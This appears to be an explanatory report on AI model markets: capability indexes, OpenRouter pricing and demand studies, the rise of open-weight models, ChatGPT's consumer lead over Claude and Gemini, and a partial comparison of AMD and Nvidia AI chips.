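Because benchmark scores tend to rise together, researchers can summarise many of them in one estimate of general capability. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* does this with item response theory, a statistical method psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model gets more credit for correctly answering questions that most others get wrong.

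The research group Epoch AI has a similar measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. The overall score correctly places both among the best models, but it would mislead a programmer who used it to choose between them.

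A general score is less informative about reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra is second on the Intelligence Index but has a far higher hallucination rate than Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 50 on the index in October. A buyer who needs a model that declines to answer when it would otherwise guess has to check the hallucination rate separately.

A company can use the general score to choose a few candidates and then try them on its own past work, with its own software and staff checking the results. Testing each model on 50 tasks would reveal a large difference, but if each model succeeds about half the time, a gap of less than 20 percentage points could be luck. To detect a gap of three points, about the lead that Claude Fable 5.2 has over GPT-6.2 Astra, the company would need roughly 2,000 tasks per model. Few companies will run a trial that large, and a company would learn more from comparing the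 two models' costs and mistakes on the first 50 tasks.

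## Do software developers buy the most capable AI model or the cheapest?

Companies that test AI models on their own work usually don't publish the results, so researchers use data from OpenRouter to see what many buyers choose. OpenRouter is a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models through a single connection. A software developer can change models there by editing one line of code, and pays the AI company's list price per token plus a small fee. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's customers used 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026.

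OpenRouter covers a small and unusual part of the market, just under 1 percent of the total market for inference according to Nagle and Yue (2025). Its figures leave out people who use the AI companies' own apps, such as ChatGPT, and large companies that negotiate contracts with the AI companies. Its customers also tend to want to be able to switch, so they probably respond more to both capability and price than other buyers do.

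### How quickly a model loses its customers

Zhang and colleagues treated each version of a model as a separate product, because its trained parameters don't change after release. They compiled weekly records for 358 versions from 41 companies, mostly from OpenRouter pages saved by the Internet Archive. They estimated each version's revenue from its tokens and list prices, and used Artificial Analysis' benchmark results to rate the versions' capability on a single scale.

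They then followed 62 "frontier" versions, which were among the most capable tenth of models when they went on sale. Counting from its fourth week, when developers had had time to try it, the median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. After a year it had lost about 96 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80 percent of OpenRouter's revenue in early 2025. Its price never changed, but it lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

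A model version can lose share without losing revenue. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than at the start.

Rivals' newer versions took about four fifths of the lost share. The company's own newer versions took most of the rest, and price cuts on older versions accounted for almost none of the loss. To calculate this, Zhang and colleagues assumed that a version at least 26 weeks old stays equally attractive if its price doesn't change. Any fall in the combined share of such versions therefore measures how much more attractive the alternatives have become.

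The result is sensitive to that assumption. If only versions at least a year old count as the stable group, the part of the loss due to rivals falls to 53 percent. If developers prefer to stay with one company when they upgrade, that company's newer versions account for about a third of the loss, though rivals still account for more.

The timing of releases doesn't help confirm that rivals drew developers away. Model versions lost about 23 percent of their share in the four weeks after a comparable rival came out, but they also lost about 21 percent in the few four-week periods when none did. Comparable rivals came out more than once every two weeks on average, so developers may have spent those periods moving to models released earlier.

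Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that developers were actively replacing their models. They studied 277 applications that buy from OpenRouter and found that older versions lost share within the same application at nearly the same rate as across OpenRouter. New frontier versions that became one of an application's ten most-used models typically did so within about a week of going on sale.

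### What capability and price are worth

To separate the effects of capability and price, Zhang and colleagues compared the versions on sale in the same week, using this equation:

*ln(s / s₀) = θk − λ ln(p) + other factors*

Here *s* is a version's share of OpenRouter's tokens, and *s₀* is the combined share of free models and models too small or obscure to identify. Capability, *k*, is measured in standard deviations, which show how widely the models vary, and *p* is the price per token. The other factors include the model's speed, how much text it can take in at once, and which company made it. θ measures how strongly capability attracts buyers, and λ measures how strongly price deters them.

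The main estimate of θ is 2.74, which means that a version one standard deviation more capable than another, and otherwise the same, has about 15 times the share (*e*^2.74). The best models gained roughly one standard deviation in a year, which helps to explain why versions lose share so fast. A version that stays the same for a year falls about that far behind, so it should keep only about 7 percent of its share. The median frontier version actually kept about 4 percent.

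The estimate of λ is 0.69, which gives a price elasticity of about −0.7. If a company cut its price by 10 percent, developers would use about 7.5 percent more tokens, so its revenue would fall by about 3 percent.

The two coefficients imply that a model one standard deviation behind has to be cheaper by a factor of *e*^(2.74/0.69), or about 53, to make up for the gap. If a given number of tokens from the better model costs $10, the same number from the weaker one would have to cost 19 cents.

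That figure is probably much too high, because λ is probably too low. The equation can't include everything developers care about. If expensive models are also more reliable, for instance, developers may buy them for their reliability and seem to hardly mind the price. The low estimate also implies that AI companies are underpricing their models. A company facing an elasticity of −0.7 could raise its price, sell fewer tokens and still take in more money, so it should keep raising the price until buyers became more sensitive to it.

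Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate λ by using DeepSeek's very cheap models of January 2025 as a natural experiment. But the same calculation gave similar answers for other eight-week periods, so it wasn't measuring the response to DeepSeek. They also estimated λ from what happened when companies changed the price of an existing version, and from profit margins. A typical gross margin of 73 percent implies a λ between about 1.4 and 1.9, though that margin comes from open-weight models, because the costs of closed ones are secret.

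| Basis for the estimate | λ | Price advantage needed, with θ fixed at 2.74 | Price advantage needed, with θ adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of versions on sale | 0.69 | 53 times | 53 times |
| Changes in a version's own price | 0.87 | 23 times | 32 times |
| Margin on a single version | 1.39 | 7 times | 15 times |
| Margin across a company's versions | 1.87 | 4 times | 11 times |

The last column is the better guide. Capable models tend to cost more, so if high prices put buyers off more than the main estimate suggests, capability must also attract them more. In Zhang and colleagues' regressions, the attraction of capability (θ) rises by about 0.15 for every 0.1 added to price sensitivity (λ). With that adjustment, even if buyers are as sensitive to price as the margins suggest, a model that is a year behind would have to cost less than a tenth as much as the leader to be equally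 attractive.

### Do developers care about price at all?

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use and found almost no relationship between a model's price and how much people used it. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They described demand as relatively insensitive to price, because a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use.

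That comparison doesn't control for capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.15, yet developers used Claude about one and a half times as much. This pattern could occur even if every developer would immediately switch to an equally capable model that cost less.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated a short-run elasticity just above one in size. These are the effects of a 10 percent price cut according to each estimate:

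| Estimate | Increase in use |
|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues, ignoring capability | 0.5–0.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, comparison of versions | About 7.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, a version's own price changes | About 10% |
| Demirer and colleagues, short run | Slightly over 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues, profit margins | 16–22% |

Price clearly matters once researchers allow for capability, but developers take time to respond to a price change because they have to test a new model before they rely on it. Zhang and colleagues estimated that developers complete half of their response in about five and a half weeks.

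Developers can also buy both kinds of model, sending difficult requests to an expensive one and routine requests to a cheap one. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that using several models was common on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of firms used more than one model, but most still did the bulk of their work with a single one. They thought firms seemed to be trying out alternatives more than permanently dividing up their work.

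### Which jobs need the newest model?

Developers replace their models much faster for some jobs than for others. OpenRouter sorts requests by subject, so Zhang and colleagues could measure how quickly frontier versions lost share within each kind of use:

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time to lose half its share | Capability coefficient (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 3.0 |
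| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 2.1 |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 1.7 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 2.2 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 2.2 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 1.6 |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline | 1.8 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 0.5 |

Programming has the highest capability coefficient and the fastest turnover, while trivia has the lowest coefficient and one of the slowest turnover rates. The other coefficients are too close, given their margins of error, to rank with confidence.

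Translation is the exception. Given its coefficient, frontier versions should have lost half their share in about 22 weeks, but they lost none. New versions were still gaining translation work late in their first year. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12 percent of translation tokens, compared with 0.2 percent of programming tokens. Developers may care about quality when they first choose a translation model but have little reason to keep looking once they have one that works well enough. That would fit Christensen's idea that buyers stop paying for improvements they can't use.

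The cost of mistakes is another reason for the difference. Suppose a strong model costs $1 per task and fails one time in ten, while a weak model costs 15 cents and fails one time in five. If a programmer who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour to fix each failure, the average cost per task is $6.00 with the strong model and $10.15 with the weak one. If the task is translating a product description and each correction costs 50 cents, the averages are $1.05 and 25 cents. At these prices and failure rates, the strong model is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than $8.50.

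### The falling price of a given capability

A developer whose needs stay the same can pay much less every year. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability, after adjusting for speed and other features, fell by 71 percent a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 this year would cost $290 next year and $84 the year after.

Developers have to switch models to get these savings, because AI companies seldom cut the price of a version already on sale. When the price of a heavily used version did change, it was as likely to go up as down. Switching can save a lot. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, and less than two years later Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents and did better on most benchmarks (Du, 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*).

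Du also found that prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, but did not fall steadily for flagships. The flagship result is partly due to how Du defines the group. It includes only models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price fell to $5 or less would no longer count. Still, someone who always buys the newest top model shouldn't expect their bill to fall by 71 percent a year.

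At least in 2025, many developers used lower prices to buy better models rather than just paying less for the same capability. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, estimates that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. It also reports that the median capability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

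### Open-weight models take over the tokens

Comparing closed models with open-weight ones gives the clearest test of how much extra developers will pay for the best model. Any company can download and run an open-weight model, so hosting companies compete to offer it cheaply. Nagle and Yue found that closed models still handled an average of 80 percent of OpenRouter's monthly tokens, at about six times the price of open ones. At that price ratio, closed models bring in about 96 percent of the revenue.

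According to MIT Sloan, open-weight models in the study achieved about 90 percent of closed models' performance when they came out, and running them cost 87 percent less. (A saving of 87 percent implies a price ratio of nearly eight. The exact multiple depends on how the prices are averaged.)

The study used data from May to September 2025, and its picture of the market is now badly out of date. By late 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues put the open-weight share at about a third and suggested that it had reached an equilibrium. It more than doubled within months. Tunguz, a venture investor, reported a share of 69 percent in June 2026, among the tokens that could be classified as open or closed. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper from Italy's central bank, tracked the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

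| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Four US companies' closed models (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Use of the four companies' closed models almost tripled in the first half of 2026, but their share fell sharply because use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold. Much of the change in share therefore came from new work going to other models, although some customers did switch. Taboga reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

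Closed models probably still earn most of the money. If they have 31 percent of the tokens, as in Tunguz's figures, and still cost six times as much as open models, they collect about 73 percent of the revenue. Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic alone earned between a third and two thirds of OpenRouter's revenue in most weeks up to May 2026.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Early open-weight models succeeded in large part because of their low prices. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning.

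Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, competed more on capability. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at release and charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5. But it used about twice as many tokens as the median model on the same tests. Running the whole index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of only 29 percent despite the 50 percent lower token price. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast. Demand was still so strong that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within days and had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers.

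The capability gap between open-weight models and the frontier has also narrowed. Zhang and colleagues found that the best open-weight model was 0.76 standard deviations behind the frontier in early 2024 and 0.39 behind in spring 2026. At the pace the frontier was moving, those gaps equal about nine months and four and a half months.

The demand equation shows how much difference this makes to the price an open-weight model can charge:

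| Gap behind the frontier | Price advantage needed (λ = 0.69) | Price advantage needed (λ = 1.87, θ adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 standard deviations (early 2024) | 20 times | 6 times |
| 0.39 standard deviations (spring 2026) | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.26 standard deviations (hypothetical three-month gap) | 3 times | 1.9 times |

With a sixfold price advantage, an open-weight model would at best have broken even in early 2024 but would have come out ahead by 2026. This fits the direction of the shift but doesn't explain why so much of it happened in six months, since the gap had been narrowing for two years. Programming agents, which use huge numbers of tokens, were also becoming more common, and a sixfold price difference matters more on a large bill.

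### Why did developers pay more for closed models?

Nagle and Yue found that developers on OpenRouter sent most of their tokens to closed models in 2025, even though they could see cheaper models that scored nearly as well and could switch by editing one line. Taboga quotes an estimate from this research that moving suitable work to open-weight models would save about $25 billion a year worldwide. Whether developers wasted that money depends on why they chose closed models.

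Open-weight models stayed below 30 percent of tokens despite costing about 90 percent less than closed models at the same measured intelligence. The simplest explanation is that closed models were better in ways the benchmarks missed. Demirer and colleagues drew this conclusion from those figures in a 2025 paper, quoted in the newsletter essay *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Small differences in reliability can also add up over a long task. If a job has 20 steps and each must succeed, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right will finish 82 percent of jobs, while one that gets 98 percent right will finish 67 percent.

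How well an open-weight model works also depends on the company hosting it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 companies offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Hosts of the same model often charged similar prices but differed in speed, how much text they accepted and how they handled errors. A developer who tried a good model on a poor host might reasonably have gone back to Claude.

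Trust is a second possible reason. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier that documents how it handles data and accepts legal liability, and a downloaded model comes with neither. When the supplier is in China, laws requiring companies to cooperate with state intelligence add to the concern. Customers can avoid sending data to China by running the model on their own computers or using a host elsewhere, but they would still have to check the model for faults.

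We can't learn much about trust from OpenRouter's data, because the organisations with the strictest requirements mostly buy through contracts that don't appear in it. Zhang and colleagues' equation includes a term for open-weight models, which shows no clear penalty. But the equation also adjusts for which company made each model, so the term mainly compares open and closed models from the same company and wouldn't capture any distrust of DeepSeek or Moonshot.

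The work of switching also affects which model developers use. Changing the model's name in the code is easy, but a developer may also have to rewrite instructions that worked well with the old model, repeat tests and reconnect other software. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in their fifth month, while later groups left sooner. They think the first group stayed because the model was the first to solve their problem. The later groups may also have left sooner because they had newer alternatives to try soon after they arrived.

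Frontier versions lose share quickly, which is hard to reconcile with high switching costs. Switching costs might still hold back small customers because, as with moving software to Arm, the saving grows with use but the cost hardly does. If testing a new model takes $5,000 of an engineer's time and the model is 80 percent cheaper, a company that spends $50,000 a month on its current model recovers the cost in less than four days, while one that spends $100 a month needs more than five years.

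Finally, some developers may not have known how good the cheaper models were. This seems less likely on OpenRouter, which lists prices and usage side by side, than among companies that buy from a single supplier. But developers can't judge from prices and usage how well a model will do their own work, and many may not have thought the savings were worth the effort of finding out.

The shift in 2026 makes it unlikely that distrust or switching costs kept most OpenRouter customers from using open-weight models. Those obstacles remained, but the models had improved and customers had many more tokens to pay for. This suggests that much of the extra money developers spent in 2025 bought something they valued, so the $25 billion estimate probably overstates the waste. The estimate may be closer to the truth for routine work such as sorting emails, where a slightly weaker model works just as well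 and a mistake does little harm.

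## Why does the most capable AI model not have the most users?

OpenRouter's customers can compare hundreds of models, but most people who use AI just open a chatbot on their phone or computer. In late 2026 the most popular chatbot is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which has more than four users for every one who uses Anthropic's Claude. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index, but OpenAI's best model is only about three points behind, a small gap in capability.

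### How large is ChatGPT's lead?

The research firm Sensor Tower estimates how many different people use each assistant in a month, on the web or in an app. By this measure, ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of users at the end of May, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). The marketing agency Graphite counts sessions instead, and estimated that ChatGPT had over 81 percent of sessions across six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

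| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, May 2026 | Over 1.1 billion | 662 million | 245 million |
| Share of users, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Minutes per user per month | 215 | 100 | 120 |
| Share of sessions, September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Company revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | – | $17 billion |

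Sensor Tower's method probably understates the share of AI assistant users who use ChatGPT. Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion for all three, so the method seems to count someone who uses two assistants twice. If ten people use ChatGPT and five of them also use Gemini, this method gives ChatGPT a 67 percent share, even though all ten use it.

Counting sessions favours ChatGPT because its users open it more often. Graphite's earlier report, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, explains that a website visit ends after 30 minutes of inactivity, while an app session is a period of active use. A person who opens ChatGPT five times in a day and Gemini once counts as one user of each, but ChatGPT gets five of the six sessions.

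That explains only part of the difference. Dividing September's sessions by May's users gives about 56 a month for each ChatGPT user and fewer than 12 for each Gemini user, a ratio of about five to one. But figures for January 2026 in The Decoder show over 100 monthly sessions per user for ChatGPT on phones and about 50 for Gemini, a ratio of only about two to one. The two firms may be counting Gemini differently, for example when someone opens it through an Android feature. Graphite could not check the app data it used, and most sessions take place in apps. It also left out Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI.

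If the average minutes apply to all users, ChatGPT has about 71 percent of the time people spend on these three assistants, which is between the two other measures.

ChatGPT's use is growing, but its share of the app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent, according to figures from the data company Apptopia in Fortune (2026). Graphite's figure for ChatGPT's share in late 2025 was 89 percent, based on five chatbots.

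Anthropic ranks first by revenue, although the companies count revenue differently. The Chinese news report *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that Anthropic includes sales made by its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. If partner sales explain the whole difference, Anthropic's method would raise OpenAI's quarterly revenue to about $14 billion, still below Anthropic's $17 billion.

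### Being first and being known

ChatGPT's website opened in November 2022, four months before the websites for Claude and Google's Bard, which was later renamed Gemini. ChatGPT had a longer head start on phones, with an iPhone app that came out nine months before Gemini's and a year before Claude's. The lead in apps matters because 83 percent of sessions worldwide take place in them, according to Graphite.

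Being early was not enough, though. Perplexity opened its website only a month after ChatGPT's and released its iPhone app two months before ChatGPT's, but it is still a small competitor. ChatGPT also became famous almost at once, and many people who later wanted to try AI already knew its name. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an investor who cited OpenAI's "strong consumer brand and presence" as an advantage.

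A chatbot has less of a network effect than a telephone or an operating system. Someone who asks for a recipe gains almost nothing when a stranger joins the same service. An early lead can still last, because people recommend what they use and many never try anything else.

Events in March 2026 suggest that publicity can move users quickly. OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, while Anthropic declined a partnership with it. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate in the week of 9–15 March, and many of them seem to have switched to Claude. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT for the first five days of March. Its share of American users rose from 4.4 percent to nearly 14 percent in the year to May.

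These people left ChatGPT because of a political decision, not because Claude had become more capable. Their departure also shows that leaving was easy for anyone with a strong enough reason.

### Free use and saved history

OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, or roughly 9 percent of ChatGPT's monthly users. Noqta cites a Sensor Tower estimate that 13 percent of Claude's users subscribe, the highest rate of any assistant. Most users of every assistant therefore pay nothing.

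Free use helped ChatGPT reach a billion people, but it doesn't explain why they prefer ChatGPT to Gemini or Claude, which also have free versions. Free use also protects the leader from cheaper rivals. A disk drive maker could offer a smaller drive for $1,000 less, but a newcomer can't undercut a free chatbot, so it has to win on quality, convenience or publicity.

Free users are expensive to serve. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, though much of that loss had other causes. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, or about a dollar for each user who doesn't pay. Investors are in effect paying for much of the free service, like the owner of a new technology who subsidises early buyers in the hope of charging them later.

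Saved conversations and memory can discourage people from switching assistants, because an assistant that already knows a user's job, family and preferences needs less explanation. If teaching a new assistant all this takes two hours, and the new assistant then saves five minutes a week, the user recovers the time in under six months. If it saves only one minute a week, that takes more than two years, and many people would reasonably keep their current assistant.

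We don't know how many people this keeps from switching. It doesn't stop everyone, since many people left ChatGPT in March. People can also use a second assistant without giving up the first. The venture capital firm a16z reports that about 20 percent of weekly ChatGPT web users also use Gemini in the same week.

### Where bundling worked

Google, Microsoft and Meta can offer an AI assistant to people who never looked for one. Google builds Gemini into Android phones and Workspace, its office software. Microsoft has added Copilot to Office, and Meta has added Meta AI to WhatsApp.

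Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* gives the results of a survey of American adults in February 2026. These are the percentages who said they ever used each assistant:

| Age | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 44 | 24 | 17 | 14 | 6 |
| 18–29 | 61 | 30 | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| 30–49 | 55 | 34 | 22 | 17 | 9 |
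| 50–64 | 37 | 20 | 19 | 13 | 4 |
| 65 and over | 19 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Bundling clearly gave Copilot and Meta AI more reach. Nearly three times as many Americans had used Copilot as had used Claude, though these figures date from just before Claude's surge in March. Differences in use by age also fit this explanation. Young adults were three times as likely as people over 65 to use ChatGPT, which people have to seek out, but only 1.4 times as likely to use Meta AI, which appears in an app they may already have. Copilot was most popular among people of working age, who are the most likely to use Office.

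Wide reach did not make the assistant in Office or the one in WhatsApp a market leader. Far more people have these apps than use the assistants in them, and the survey counts someone who tried an assistant once the same as someone who uses it every day.

Gemini has gained the most. Huang attributes its growth partly to Android and Google's other services. These don't fully explain it, because Gemini has had an Android app since February 2024 and much of its growth came later, while Google was also improving its models and adding features. Distribution probably worked better for Gemini because people who tried it on their phones found a product that could compete with ChatGPT.

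People who use an assistant because it is already there may not use it much. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* reports that a slightly smaller share of users return daily to Gemini than to Claude. Gemini still has many more daily users.

### What happened when economists paid people to use Bing

A field experiment on search engines helps separate the effects of quality and habit on a leader's market position, which market shares alone can't do. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2025) examines why Google has about 90 percent of the world's web searches. The researchers recruited 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop computers, recorded their searches with a browser extension, and randomly assigned them to groups.

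One group just had to choose a search engine and got help setting it up. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in this group chose Microsoft's Bing. Judging by that result alone, nearly all of them used Google because they preferred it.

The economists offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks. When offered $10, 58 percent of Google users switched. After the two weeks, they had to choose again without payment, and 33 percent of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Of those who stayed, 66 percent said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. Many Google users had therefore preferred Google without knowing what Bing was like.

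A third group got $10 to change their default search engine to Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back. Bing's share among those who accepted was 66 percent after a week and still 46 percent after two months. Of those who kept using Bing, 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether people would leave Bing if its results got worse. For some participants, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results, so the most relevant links came last on the page. People noticed and rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points.

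They then used a statistical model to estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent if switching took no effort, everyone paid attention and everyone knew how good both search engines were. Assuming two equally attractive search engines would each get half the searches, Google's share is 39 points above an even split. Roughly 13 of those points come from habit, defaults and mistaken beliefs, and the other 26 from a real preference for Google.

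This result supports both sides of the argument about whether the better product wins. Most people would choose Google even if they knew both products well, but Google's lead is larger than its quality justifies.

Making people choose a search engine when they install a browser would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, because they would choose before trying Bing. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise its share by 39 points but leave each consumer worse off by $73 a year, since many would end up with a search engine they disliked. If people started with Bing and had to choose later, Google would lose 15 points and consumers would be about as well off as before.

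We can't apply these percentages directly to chatbots. The participants were paid survey takers and were better educated than the average American, and people come to use search engines and chatbots in different ways. Google is the default search engine on many devices, whereas the assistants that come with phones and office software are ChatGPT's rivals. Hundreds of millions of people downloaded ChatGPT anyway, so inattention is unlikely to explain how it gained its lead. More plausibly, it has kept that lead because people lack experience with its rivals. In Pew's survey, 94 percent of American adults had not used Claude, so they could hardly have known whether they would like it better.

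### What companies pay for

Companies have more reason than individuals to compare models carefully, because a large company's bill can run to millions of dollars and its programmers quickly find out if a model's code doesn't work. Anthropic does much better with companies than with the general public. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT dominates personal uses* (Nolan, 2025) described Claude as ahead in business use. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* attributes much of Anthropic's growth in 2026 to the coding tool Claude Code.

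Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). About half of OpenAI's $10 billion came from businesses. If nearly all of Anthropic's revenue did too, Anthropic earned over three times as much from businesses as OpenAI did. Allowing for partner sales, which are mostly to businesses, could reduce that ratio to about two to one.

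These figures measure how much companies spend, not how many companies chose each supplier. A software company whose coding agents run all day may spend as much as thousands of small offices. Anthropic's lead therefore mainly reflects its popularity for coding, which is also where OpenRouter's customers care most about capability.

Companies consider more than a model's score when choosing which one to buy. OpenAI's business revenue doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, although in early September its best model was still behind Anthropic's on the Intelligence Index. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the recovery to competitive new models, large price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Forlini cites a report that more software engineers were using OpenAI's models after the price cuts, and Anthropic responded with its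 own discounts.

OpenAI's total revenue rose by nearly 50 percent that quarter. Anthropic's rose by about 47 percent, after more than doubling the quarter before. Anthropic still added more in dollars, about $5.4 billion compared with OpenAI's $3.3 billion. Both capability and price evidently matter to companies, but OpenAI improved its models and cut its prices at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from revenue how much each contributed.

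### Do people need the best model?

People may stay with ChatGPT because it answers their questions well enough, or because they can't tell that another assistant would answer them better.

The way people use ChatGPT supports the first explanation. Graphite's report cites an OpenAI and Harvard study of about a million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025. In 52 percent of them, people wanted information or advice, such as who was president after Lincoln. In another 35 percent, they wanted ChatGPT to do something, such as make an email more formal. Any leading model can handle these examples. The Bing experiment also supports it, because people who noticed worse search results mostly kept using them.

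That experiment also gives some support to the second explanation, since many people underrated Bing until they tried it. But when two models are close in quality, trying them may not be enough to show which is better. Suppose one assistant answers 96 percent of a person's questions well and another answers 98 percent. Someone who asks 20 questions a week would get one more good answer from the better assistant every two and a half weeks. To detect the difference reliably, they would have to ask each assistant more than 1,000 questions, which would take about a year.

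For everyday questions, the two explanations therefore lead to much the same conclusion, because a difference too small to notice in a year is usually too small to justify switching.

The model people choose differs from the one they need when a mistake is serious and they can't see it. A programmer usually learns that code is wrong when it fails, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may never find out that the answer was wrong. That person may need a more reliable model and have no way of knowing it.

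Researchers could test this by repeating the Bing experiment with chatbots. They could pay people to use a different assistant for two weeks, then let them choose freely, and have experts check both assistants' answers to the participants' questions. If people went back to ChatGPT and its answers were just as good, they would have lost nothing by staying with it. If they went back even though the other assistant had made fewer serious mistakes, they would be choosing the worse product for those questions.

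## Why is the AI chip with the best specifications not always the most useful?

People who use a chatbot never see the chips it runs on, but its maker may spend billions of dollars on them. Nvidia leads the market for these AI accelerators. In late 2023 AMD launched a rival, the MI300X, that looked better than Nvidia's H100 on almost every line of the specification sheet:

| | AMD MI300X | Nvidia H100 |
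|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 1,307 | 989 |
| Memory | 192 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.3 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second |
| Links to other chips in the server | 448 GB per second | 450 GB per second |

The research firm SemiAnalysis spent five months testing both chips. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, reported that the MI300X was slower at training with AMD's publicly released software. They compared choosing a chip by its specifications to choosing a camera by its megapixels.

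### What a buyer needs from a chip

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can multiply them.

Memory size determines how many chips a model needs. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB if each parameter occupies two bytes. It fits on one MI300X but needs two H100s.

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip can read that memory. A chip running a simple language model reads all the model's parameters each time it generates a token. If the same model is compressed to 70 GB, an H100 can read it about 48 times a second and an MI300X about 76 times, so one user could get at most that many tokens per second. When many people use the model at once, one reading can serve them all, and arithmetic speed matters more.

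Large models run on many chips that constantly exchange results. Any two H100s in a server can exchange data at their full 450 GB per second because switches connect them. The MI300X's 448 GB per second is the total of seven separate links, one to each of the other chips in the server. Two MI300Xs can therefore exchange only 64 GB per second, so sending 4.5 GB between them takes 70 milliseconds, compared with 10 between two H100s.

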